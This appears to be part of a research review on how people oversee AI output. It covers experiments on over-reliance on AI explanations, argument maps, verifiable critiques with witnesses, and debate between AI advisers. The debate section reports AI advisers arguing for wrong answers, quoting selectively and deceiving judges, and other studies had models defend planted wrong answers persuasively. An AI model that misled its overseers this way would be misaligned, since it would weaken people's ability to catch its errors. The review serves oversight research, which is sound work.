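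The researchers' account of the benefits has changed. In the 2025 paper, both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than working alone. A later version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), attributes an improvement only to recommendations without rationales. It also reports that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", the cases in which a person rightly rejects the AI's advice, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Evaluators with rationales rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have let advance, though the panel's standard is itself a matter of judgment, unlike the exit from a maze.

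*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers some direct evidence that people read explanations instead of checking. In its eye-tracking experiment, participants considered an AI's advice about staff rotas. When the screen included explanations, they looked more at the explanations and less at the rota they were judging. Yet they accepted no more of the advice and were no more confident, so less checking didn't measurably increase deference here. Three participants never noticed the explanations, and two found them too wordy.

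Other recent results point in a similar direction:

- Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students 15 diagnostic decisions each. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.
- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that narratives made people rely on the AI somewhat more without substantially changing their accuracy, however persuasive the narratives were. There were early signs that the most persuasive ones could make decisions worse.
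- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the experiment on marketplace listings, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They also raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show people telling right advice from wrong.

### Written explanations that helped people catch mistakes

Persuasive prose doesn't always make people worse at catching errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with help from an AI that answered six correctly. The expert-written explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, and ChatGPT-5 wrote the others.

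| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the AI's explanations, people accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, which deference alone can't produce. They were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

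The result is striking, but each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for corrected mistakes. Two different measures would rarely produce identical statistics, so the reported significance of the second result may be unreliable.

In a separate experiment on visual puzzles, 100 people chose the shape that completed a pattern. Those who saw the AI's written explanations corrected its mistakes least often of any group, 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities instead. The differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The groups also received advice from different AI models, so the mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

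SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the researchers originally called the paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and gave it a more cautious title in August 2026. The essay also suggests why the tasks might differ. If an explanation says that an argument in an LSAT question confuses correlation with causation, the reader can check this against the question. An explanation of a visual pattern has to turn shapes into words, and the reader has to turn the words back into shapes, as with the written directions through the maze.

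This reading is plausible, but it leaves a puzzle about the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from expert explanations on the same kind of question, and Cohen and colleagues' participants did much better with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with the experts'. The experts' explanations were at most two sentences long, and perhaps they didn't contain enough for a reader to test. If so, shortening an explanation could make it quicker to read but harder to check. Finding out would take an experiment that varied only the length.

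### Ways to prevent deference, and what they cost

If people defer because they see a verdict before they have thought about the question, an obvious remedy is to slow them down, for instance by making them wait for the AI's advice or commit to an answer before seeing it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) treats such measures, known as cognitive forcing, as one of four main ways to design AI advice. It also notes that when an AI gives only recommendations, experts tend to rely on their own knowledge while novices over-rely on the tool, so non-expert overseers have the most to gain from a remedy.

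The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise it, forcing people to think made them rely less on wrong advice but also less on right advice, which cancelled much of the benefit. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for anyone designing a tool that people can switch off.

Asking people to answer first doesn't guarantee that they won't defer to the AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then switch. Among people without AI experience who read text explanations, 76.7% switched when they had been wrong and the AI was right, but 73.3% also switched when they had been right and the AI was wrong. People with AI experience made this second mistake most often with bar-chart explanations, where 59.0% abandoned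 a right answer.

Cohen and colleagues found a different problem when they had 27 people answer visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy was 37.0% before any advice, 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they read or saw an explanation. Participants saw on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better if they had copied it. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting suggestion. Answering first may have made some people stick with their mistakes, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

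The three stages are still useful for research because they separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed when people saw the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61), but it rose to 3.81 after they saw the explanation, even though the explanation hadn't made them more accurate. If an overseer reports feeling surer after reading a critique, that isn't evidence that they have checked it.

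Another remedy is to show the evidence and leave out the verdict. Si and colleagues did this by giving people passages to read. For 100 claims, including 22 that ChatGPT got wrong, people would spend about 253 minutes with the passages and 101 minutes with the explanations. With the passages, they would judge about four more of the 22 correctly but about six fewer of the other 78, because passages are harder to interpret than a correct explanation. Using passages instead of explanations therefore makes sense only if being misled by the AI is much worse than making one's own mistakes.

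Checking a claim with both the passages and the explanation took slightly longer than with the passages alone (2.7 minutes per claim). When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 43% with both, compared with 54% with the passages alone. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that attaching sources to a verdict undoes the verdict's influence.

A less demanding approach is to interrupt people only when the AI is likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues tried this by explaining only the AI's chosen answer when the AI was confident, and adding the case for the next most likely answer when it was not. On the reviews, the 25 less confident answers included seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on those answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because after doubting the AI's answer they still had to work out the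 right one.

Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance in the mazes. This needs no change to the format, but it works only if people can check once they decide to try.

### From explanations to critiques

A critique is often easier to check than an explanation of an answer. Someone has to follow a whole line through a maze to confirm that the route is right, but needs to look at only one point to confirm that the line crosses a wall there. In the maze experiments, the line that turned blue worked much like a critique that points to a fault, but it was never a false alarm. The 0% over-reliance suggests that people will use a correct complaint about a visible fault, but it doesn't show whether they would reject an incorrect one.

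An overseer can usually also look at the work being critiqued. Si and colleagues' participants who saw only an explanation had nothing to compare it with, so their results may exaggerate how readily people would accept a critique of a document they have in front of them. The participants who saw both the explanation and the passages are a better comparison, and they still accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts.

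Lane and colleagues' results are more worrying for critiques than for explanations in general. Their evaluators were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejecting a proposal, and a critique gives a reason to reject or change a piece of work. If the same tendency applies, a fluent but mistaken critique could be harder to resist than a fluent defence of a wrong answer. However, nobody in these experiments judged a critique, and an evaluator loses less by rejecting a competition proposal than a software owner does by changing working software.

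Critics may also be wrong much more often than the AI systems in these experiments, whose accuracy was mostly between 60% and 84%. Only about 15% of the security reports that curl received in early 2026 described genuine vulnerabilities. Si and colleagues' participants, when shown explanations with passages, accepted 87% of the right explanations and 57% of the wrong ones. If non-expert overseers judged 100 of curl's reports at the same rates, they would accept about 13 genuine reports and 48 false alarms.

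## Argument maps and other diagrams compared with prose

Readers can miss a weak step in an argument when the prose is well written. An argument map puts each claim in its own box, so the reader can check any one of them separately. Researchers first tested maps mainly as study aids. More recently, several teams have tried using maps and similar diagrams to check the reasoning of AI systems.

### How to build a map

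An argument map puts the main claim at the top, with reasons and objections below it. A reason can have further reasons below it, and an objection can have a rebuttal, so a map may have several levels. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) describes a common design in which colours distinguish reasons, objections and rebuttals, and the arrows have labels such as "because", "but" and "however".

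Each box should contain one claim. "The page is slow, so customers leave" needs two boxes, because a reader might accept the first half and doubt the second.

The map should also show which premises support the conclusion only in combination. Suppose a conclusion has three premises, each with an independent 80% chance of being true. If the conclusion needs all three, the chance that it is supported is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If any one of them is enough, the chance is about 99%. A paragraph that lists the three premises may not show which case applies.

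Here is an invented critique of a design choice in a shopping app:

> The app stores each customer's basket on their phone, but it should be on our server. Customers can't see that basket when they switch to a laptop, so we're losing sales. The phone version does work without a signal, but customers need a connection to pay anyway.

And here is a map of it:

```
The basket should be on the server, not on the phone
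 |
 +-- because: the current design loses sales
 |     |
 |     +-- because (all three needed):
 |           A. a basket on the phone doesn't appear on a laptop
 |           B. many customers switch to a laptop before paying
 |              [no evidence given]
 |           C. some who find an empty basket give up
 |              [not stated in the critique]
 |
 +-- but: a basket on the phone works without a signal
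       |
       +-- however: customers need a connection to pay anyway
```

Anyone with a phone and a laptop can check A in a minute. The critique describes what happens if customers switch devices, but it doesn't state that they do, and it omits C. Readers have to infer both premises from the word "so". If the shop's records show that hardly anyone switches, the argument about lost sales fails, even though A is true. The rebuttal is also weaker than it sounds, since somebody could fill a basket on a train and pay at home.

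A map exposes these gaps only if whoever draws it asks what else must be true for sales to suffer. A careless or biased critic could draw A alone under "the current design loses sales", and the map would look complete. Even the fuller version omits the premise that the extra sales would be worth the cost of rebuilding the app.

### What students gain from reading a finished map

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010), in *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study an argument, either 30 or 50 claims long, about whether computers can think. Some read it as text and others as a map, in colour or in black and white. Students who studied a map, with or without colour, remembered more of the argument than those who read the text, but did no better on a comprehension test.

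The 2013 paper reports three more experiments. The first used the 30-claim version of the same argument with 131 students, who studied either in a lecture hall or alone in a booth. In the second, 286 students had 15 minutes to study an argument about whether aggression has biological causes, and 199 of them took the memory test again a week later. These are the average scores:

| What students studied | Test | Text | Map |
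|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 30 claims, lecture hall | Recall, out of 28 | 5.80 | 7.97 |
| Computers, 30 claims, booth | Recall, out of 28 | 4.29 | 6.18 |
| Computers, 30 claims, lecture hall | Comprehension, out of 12 | 7.08 | 6.58 |
| Computers, 30 claims, booth | Comprehension, out of 12 | 7.44 | 6.54 |
| Aggression, 30 claims | Recall, same day, out of 24 | 7.76 | 10.83 |
| Aggression, 50 claims | Recall, same day, out of 24 | 5.26 | 6.47 |
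| Aggression, 30 claims | Recall, a week later, out of 24 | 6.28 | 7.58 |
| Aggression, 50 claims | Recall, a week later, out of 24 | 3.94 | 4.05 |

Maps clearly improved recall on the same day, but a week later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Dwyer and colleagues had expected maps to help more with larger arguments, but if anything they helped less. The recall test may also have suited map readers, because students saw a claim followed by "because" or "but" and had to fill in the rest, much like completing a branch of a map.

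In the comprehension test, students judged whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the main claim. This is closer to what an overseer needs to know, and a map shows it directly, but map readers scored slightly lower, though not significantly so. Guessing would have earned six points on average, so most students in both groups seem to have understood little, and the test could easily have missed a real benefit from maps.

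In the third experiment, 136 students read a text about gun rights. Those who then filled in 12 blanks in a map later scored 9.42 out of 24 for recall, those who filled in the same blanks in an indented outline scored 7.76, and those who wrote a summary scored 4.84. Maps and outlines both led to better recall than summaries, but the difference between maps and outlines was not significant. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy, which maps and outlines share, matters most.

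These results provide little evidence about checking critiques. An overseer can normally reread the critique and doesn't need to memorise it, and none of the tests required students to judge whether the argument was good.

### What people gain from learning to make maps

Teaching people to draw argument maps is a different intervention from giving them finished ones. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped extracts from philosophy papers and received weekly individual feedback. Seminar students improved substantially more than a comparison group on Logical Reasoning questions from the LSAT, the test that Bansal and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues also used.

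LSAT questions are in prose, so the students had become better at analysing arguments without a map in front of them. An organisation could therefore use mapping to train its overseers even if its critics never drew a map. But the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so keener students may have chosen it. The seminar also included a lot of practice and feedback, which might have helped whatever method it taught.

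Dwyer's doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (2011), criticises earlier studies of map training for similar weaknesses. It also reports on a six-week critical thinking course taught in two versions, one built around maps and the other around outlines. Afterwards, both groups were better at inductive reasoning than students who took no course, and the two groups combined were also better at analysing and evaluating arguments. In a later study, students who took an online course with maps did better on critical thinking overall and on analysing arguments than students who took no course. The training seems to help, but there is little evidence that the diagrams are the reason.

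### Finding mistakes in AI solutions to maths problems

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to look for errors in AI explanations of school maths problems. Each student saw ten explanations, all in the same format. The graph format was a flow chart of a calculation rather than an argument map, with numbers in the boxes and operations on the lines between them.

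| Format | Correctly judged right or wrong | Found the faulty step | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats significantly beat plain text on accuracy, but they did not differ significantly from one another. They shared features that the plain text lacked, including a summary of the problem and a consistent colour for each quantity, and these may explain the improvement better than the graph does. No two formats differed significantly in time.

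Nine of the ten explanations contained a planted error, so a student who called all ten wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. The students also had to identify the faulty step, which is good evidence that they were checking. But each student saw only one correct explanation, so the experiment can hardly show whether graphs cause false alarms. The paper also gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, so some of the reported significance may be unreliable, as in Cohen and colleagues' paper.

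### Graphionale, the main test of argument maps

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test. In its system, Graphionale, an AI model writes its reasoning as an argument map and then turns the map into text with headings and bullet points, so map readers and text readers get the same content. Each box in the map shows only a few words. Readers can point at a box to see the full sentence, and they can collapse branches they don't need.

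The researchers recruited 223 people online and randomly assigned each person to maps or text, and to verbal or visual puzzles. They analysed the results of the 204 who passed the attention checks. The verbal puzzles included working out when somebody could have visited a park, given where they were at other times, and putting seven objects in order using a list of clues. In the visual puzzles, people chose the shape that completed a pattern.

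Each person answered 15 questions. They gave a first answer, read the AI's reasoning and then gave a final answer. The AI argued for a wrong answer on five questions, and the researchers scored those separately from the ten it got right. The table shows how the results with maps differed from those with text.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | −14.4 points | about +11 points* |
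| Replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Rejected the AI's right answer | about +3 points* | +18.6 points |
| Accepted right answers or rejected wrong ones, overall | about +3 points* | −16.5 points |
| Time per question | No significant difference | 8.5 seconds less |
| Satisfaction, on a seven-point scale | −0.76 | +0.74 |

The figures with an asterisk follow from the coefficients of the study's statistical model, and those differences were not significant.

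On verbal puzzles, maps helped people reject wrong answers without making them much more suspicious of right ones. That is the pattern expected from better checking, although the checking was no faster. The overall benefit was small because the AI was usually right. In 15 questions, a map reader would reject about 0.7 more wrong answers and 0.3 more right ones, a net gain of roughly half a decision. At those rates, maps would improve decisions overall whenever the AI was wrong more than about 15% of the time. Many AI critics are wrong more often than that, though the threshold is very approximate.

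Maps helped most on hard verbal puzzles, where they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 19.9 points. They made no significant difference on easy puzzles, but only one of those came with a wrong answer, so that result shows very little. The result for hard puzzles rests on only four wrong answers. The statistical model accounted for differences between people, but the only difference between questions it accounted for was difficulty, so four other wrong answers might have given a noticeably different result.

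On visual puzzles, maps made people's decisions worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps gave people a false sense of understanding that replaced real checking. The shorter times and higher ratings fit this account. But if people had simply trusted the maps too much, they should have accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and instead they rejected many more right answers. It seems at least as likely that the maps were hard to use. Readers had to match phrases about sizes and shades to shapes in a picture, a problem similar to following written directions through a maze, and participants asked for the relevant parts of the picture to be highlighted.

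In both cases, people gave better ratings to the format that led to worse decisions. On verbal puzzles, where maps improved decisions, people found them more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual puzzles, they found maps more engaging and more helpful. Each person rated only the format they had used, so nobody compared the two directly, but a company that chose a format by surveying its users could easily pick the worse one.

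Maps may also suit some people better than others. On verbal puzzles, maps reduced over-reliance mainly among participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking. Those participants also became more likely to reject right answers when they used maps. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking less showed no reliable difference between the formats.

### How far the Graphionale result applies to critiques

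The verbal puzzles suited maps unusually well. Each box contained a claim that the reader could compare with the puzzle on the screen, so the map divided one long check into several short ones. In the shopping-app example, only premise A can be checked this way. To check B, an overseer needs the shop's records, and a map can show that this evidence is missing but can't supply it.

The AI's mistakes may also have been unusually easy to spot. While developing the system, Wang and colleagues had the AI argue for randomly chosen wrong answers and examined 60 of the resulting maps. Half contained a conclusion that did not follow from the evidence, 43% contained false or otherwise faulty evidence, and 17% left out something essential. The researchers then selected wrong answers with a similar mix of flaws for the experiment. When an AI critic makes a subtle, honest mistake, its argument may have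 fewer visible flaws than when it has to defend a randomly chosen answer.

Graphionale's maps also don't distinguish premises that support the conclusion only together from independent reasons, a distinction that helps make argument maps useful. Its instructions tell the AI to draw a separate arrow from each premise to the conclusion. In such a map, A, B and C would look like three separate arguments for moving the basket, and a reader who confirmed A might think the case was already fairly strong.

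### Longer reasoning and editable maps

Many AI models write out long reasoning before they answer, sometimes in more than 100 steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that helps people find mistakes in this reasoning. The tool divides the reasoning into steps and identifies which steps depend on which. It checks factual claims against web sources, tests the logic with a separate program, and marks suspected errors in red. A reader can follow the red lines back from the final answer to the step where the error began.

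In one session, a mathematics student did this with a 97-step calculation. She found that the AI had noted that it needed to borrow from the thousands column but then didn't reduce the digit.

Sixteen people tried the tool on two examples. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether an answer was correct. But the study had no plain-text comparison group, and Chen and colleagues report ratings and interviews instead of how many errors people found. Given the Graphionale results, high ratings are weak evidence that a diagram improves decisions.

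The automatic checker behind the diagram also raises many false alarms. Across 13 test cases, it caught 80% of the real errors on average, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Some false alarms came in bursts, because when the checker mistakenly flagged an early step, it also flagged later steps that depended on that one. The diagram lets a reader trace a burst to its source and dismiss the whole burst at once. However, a non-expert who can't tell that the first flag is mistaken sees a long red trail that seems to confirm it.

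Participants found it easier to locate a suspicious step than to explain what was wrong with it, especially for errors of logic. The diagrams also became hard to read as the number of links grew. One participant said that "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system that draws a map beside each answer and lets the user edit some kinds of map. In one example, a researcher asks whether to take on a fourth peer review in a month. The first map has two supporting boxes that don't connect to the main claim, so a panel of AI judges rejects it and the model redraws it. The new map gives the claim a strength of 40%. When the user raises the confidence in one box from 0.60 to 0.90, the claim's strength rises to 52%.

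An overseer can easily see how much a conclusion depends on one assumption by changing the confidence assigned to it. For example, they could lower the confidence in "many customers switch to a laptop" and see how the case for moving the basket changes. But the starting numbers are the AI model's own estimates, and readers can mistake a figure like 52% for a measurement. If the model repeatedly fails to fix a faulty map, the system shows the last version anyway.

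Nowak and colleagues tested whether drawing maps makes the AI's answers less accurate. It usually changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points, and sometimes improved it. They plan to test next whether the maps help people detect planted errors. They cite the 2013 experiments by Dwyer and colleagues as evidence that maps improve comprehension, but the comprehension test in those experiments found no significant benefit. They also caution that a map shows the reasoning an AI states, which may not be how it reached its answer. That matters less for a critique, because whether a fault is real doesn't depend on how the critic came to suspect it.

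### When a map is worth the trouble

The best argument for maps is still that an overseer can check each box separately. This is most useful when a critique depends on several premises that require different kinds of knowledge, as in the shopping-app example. A map adds little to a complaint that "/safedir2/x" gets past a check, because the overseer can test that by running the function.

Maps also take time to learn. Dwyer and colleagues gave their students a 50-minute lecture but suspected this was too little for maps to improve comprehension. An overseer who handles critiques every day could soon recover that time, but someone who sees one a month might do better with text.

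Diagrams are also limited in size. In the interviews that guided Graphionale's design, one participant suggested at most three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. That allows 9 to 20 boxes, fewer than the 30 claims in the smaller of the arguments students studied. A critic with more to say could collapse the minor branches, but that might hide the weak premise.

An indented outline with "because" or "but" in front of each line may provide much of the benefit of a map. It works in an ordinary review comment, and outlines did about as well as maps in both the recall experiment and the training course. But Graphionale's text had headings and bullet points, and maps still beat it on hard verbal puzzles. Nobody seems to have compared a map with a properly labelled outline as a way to check a critique.

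There is less evidence that a tidy diagram persuades people by its looks. On Graphionale's visual puzzles, people accepted more wrong answers with maps than with text, but the difference could be due to chance. The risk that a critic will leave out the weak step is better documented. Of the maps for wrong answers, 17% lacked something essential, and a reader can check every box in such a map and find nothing false.

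One precaution is to have someone other than the critic, such as a colleague or a second AI system, draw the map from the critic's prose and add any premise the argument needs. The overseer also needs access to the original wording, because a box with three or four words may drop a qualification. *ProofDiff* (2026), a tool for comparing AI-written mathematical proofs, is a good model. Selecting a box opens the passage it came from and the claims it depends on. In the shopping-app map, the box for premise C would open no passage, so the overseer would know to ask the critic about that premise.

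## Critiques that carry evidence: quotations, counterexamples and failing tests

An argument map can show that a premise lacks evidence, but the critic still has to supply the evidence. Some critics leave out the argument and give the overseer something to check, such as an input that breaks a program or a sentence from the document in dispute. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help mainly by making answers easier to verify, critiques like these should help overseers more than prose critiques do.

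### Witnesses and limited budgets

Marro and colleagues give this idea a precise form. In their framework, a critique consists of a claim that something is wrong and a witness that a checker can verify by looking at only a small part of the work. The checker has a limited budget of time and effort, B, and carries out this procedure:

```
Check(w; q, a, B)  →  upheld, rejected or unresolved
```

Here q is the question, a is the answer being criticized and w is the witness. In the file-opening example, q is the instruction to open only files inside "/safedir", a is the function, and w is the path "/safedir2/x". A checker with a one-minute limit runs the function on that path. The checker upholds the critique if the function accepts the path and dismisses the critique if the function rejects the path. If the checker can't get the function to run within the minute, the result is unresolved.

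Marro and colleagues require checkers to be sound, meaning they never uphold an invalid witness. One upheld witness then proves that the answer is wrong, since a correct function has no path that it wrongly lets through. The lack of an upheld witness doesn't prove the answer correct, because the critics may have been too weak to find one or the budget too small to check it. Marro and colleagues therefore call a surviving answer "critique-resilient" rather than correct, and the label applies only to the critics, checker and budget used.

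Some wrong answers survived in their own experiment. A stronger AI model compared pairs of surviving answers to the same mathematics question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong. The rate was 14–18% in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, the weakest model, and at most 0.4% in pairs from the four strongest. Two wrong answers can also agree, so the comparison doesn't show how many wrong answers survived in total.

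Real checkers aren't perfectly sound either, so Zhang and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of two error rates: how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Suppose a checker reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, and 30 out of 200 critiques are right, about the share of reports to curl that were genuine in early 2026. The checker upholds 27 of the right critiques and 17 of the wrong ones, so only 61% of the upheld critiques are right. If a second person independently checked those 44 with the same accuracy, about 24 right critiques and 2 wrong ones would remain. When most critiques are wrong, a witness upheld by one fallible checker is useful evidence but well short of proof.

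Marro and colleagues also let critics claim that an answer is obscure, meaning that nobody can verify it within the budget because important steps are missing or vague. The witness for this claim is the specific gap, such as an undefined symbol or an unjustified major step. If the checker upholds the claim, the answer loses just as if it had been wrong.

Letting critics object that an answer is too obscure to check makes authors responsible for writing answers that others can check. An overseer could apply the same rule to critics and reject a bare verdict such as "This function is not secure", since it contains nothing to check. But an obscure answer can still be correct, and what counts as obscure depends on the checker. A mathematician may quickly fill a gap in a proof that other readers can't. A non-expert who applied the rule strictly would have to reject almost every research-level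 proof, and many correct critiques as well.

### AI models criticising each other's mathematics

In the experiment, eight AI models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question and its answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other seven models tried to answer each question, and the model that had written it either accepted their answers or criticised them. The two models could then debate the critique for up to five turns each, and the remaining models voted on it. A unanimous vote was final, and human judges decided the rest. The judges all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including AI models, and could skip questions outside their competence.

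After Marro and colleagues removed faulty questions, 1,897 of the original 2,464 attempts remained. The question-writers criticised 618 answers. The AI judges unanimously upheld 566 critiques, unanimously rejected 10 and sent 44 to people, which adds up to 620 rather than 618. People also judged 17 claims about the questions and their writers' own answers, as well as 125 from earlier rounds and preliminary experiments.

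The labelling took about 90 hours, which is about half an hour per claim if the total covers all 186 claims, or almost an hour and a half if it covers only the 61 from the main experiment. Some of that time went on second and third opinions, and the claims were ones that had divided the AI judges. Even so, people with advanced degrees took a long time to check each narrow claim.

Marro and colleagues also had each AI model judge the claims that people had judged, and report that even the weak models consistently agreed with the people. In a separate analysis, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95% of its verdicts on critiques. This suggests that someone can recognise a fault in an answer without being able to solve the problem, which would help non-expert overseers.

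These results provide little evidence about whether a weak judge can reject a bad critique. The AI judges upheld about 91% of the critiques on answers, so a judge who upheld every critique without reading it would also have had a high agreement rate. Marro and colleagues also report F1, a score that ignores agreement on rejected critiques. Together, the two scores imply that nearly all the agreement came from critiques that both models upheld.

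The rankings of the eight models also hardly changed when a weak model replaced people as the final judge. But people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes behind those rankings (about 2%), so even a poor replacement could not have changed them much.

One of the disputed cases shows how a weak judge can go wrong. An answer had confused the Hilbert–Schmidt norm with the trace norm, two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical object. The critic pointed this out and the answering model admitted it. The judge, GPT-3.5, still voted for the answering model, even though it explained that the admission showed the critique was valid.

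The experiment didn't compare formats, because nobody judged the same complaint with and without its witness. It also can't show how well non-experts would do, because the human judges had advanced training and saw only the claims on which the AI judges disagreed, together with the debate about each. A better test would give non-experts equal numbers of right and wrong critiques and show each person some with a witness and some without.

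### Quotations from a text the judge can't read

The simplest evidence a critique of a document can carry is a quotation. CriticGPT, for example, attaches its comments to passages it quotes from the work. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, so a reader who trusts the program doesn't have to look them up.

Researchers have tested such quotations in debates, where two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had 21 people choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The advisers were AI models that had the whole story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran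 a similar experiment in which most of the advisers were student debaters.

Both teams compared debate to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often the human judges were right.

| Experiment | Advisers | Two opposing advisers | One adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
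| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested |

In two of the three comparisons, judges did better with opposing advisers. Michael and colleagues found no benefit with GPT-4, which supplied far fewer quotations than people did. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters.

Verified quotations did not stop single advisers from misleading judges. In the experiment with human advisers, single advisers revealed more of the story than pairs of debaters (5.8% compared with 3.5%), yet their judges made more mistakes. Single advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of mistakes with a single AI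 adviser. These advisers quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. The judge could not tell whether the adviser was hiding contrary evidence or none existed.

In a debate, the opponent can quote a passage that the other adviser left out. But the most common cause of mistakes in both teams' debates was that the adviser with the right answer failed to use the best evidence (67% of mistakes with AI advisers and 46% with people). An overseer who reads one critic's quotations without access to the document is in the same position as a judge with only one adviser. A simple precaution would be to let whoever produced the work reply with quotations of their own.

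### Do quotations need an argument?

These debates combined quotations with arguments, so they don't show which of the two helped. Earlier experiments separated them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 words. Unlike the judges in the later debates, these workers could search the story themselves. They had either the story alone, the story with short excerpts that writers had chosen to support each of the two answers, or the story with the excerpts and a written argument for each answer. Clicking on an excerpt took them to that place in the story.

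Workers were most accurate with the excerpts alone and least accurate with only the story. The median worker took 69 seconds with only the story, 54 with excerpts, and 57 with excerpts and arguments. Fast checking should produce this pattern, although the workers were choosing between two answers, not judging a critique. Parrish and colleagues detected no benefit from adding the arguments, and a quarter of the workers they surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

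Perhaps the arguments failed because they didn't respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding a round of counter-arguments and allowing up to five minutes for each decision. The 16 judges had all done well in a pilot, and they could abstain if they weren't sure. These are their final answers under the ordinary scoring rules:

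| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The difference was not statistically significant, but the arguments showed no sign of helping. When a new scoring rule encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments again made no significant difference.

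Parrish and colleagues compared excerpts with and without arguments, for judges who could see the story. The later debate experiments compared two opposing advisers with one adviser or none, for judges who couldn't see it. Both sets of results could be true, though they may seem to conflict, if quotations give judges most of the help and arguments add little.

Khan and colleagues found some direct support for this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when the advisers could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Prose gave the adviser with the wrong answer more ways to mislead. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 also said they relied mainly on the quotations. But Khan and colleagues didn't test people with quotations alone, because they thought quotations with arguments were more natural to read.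 People who can't see the source may need at least a sentence to explain why a quotation matters.

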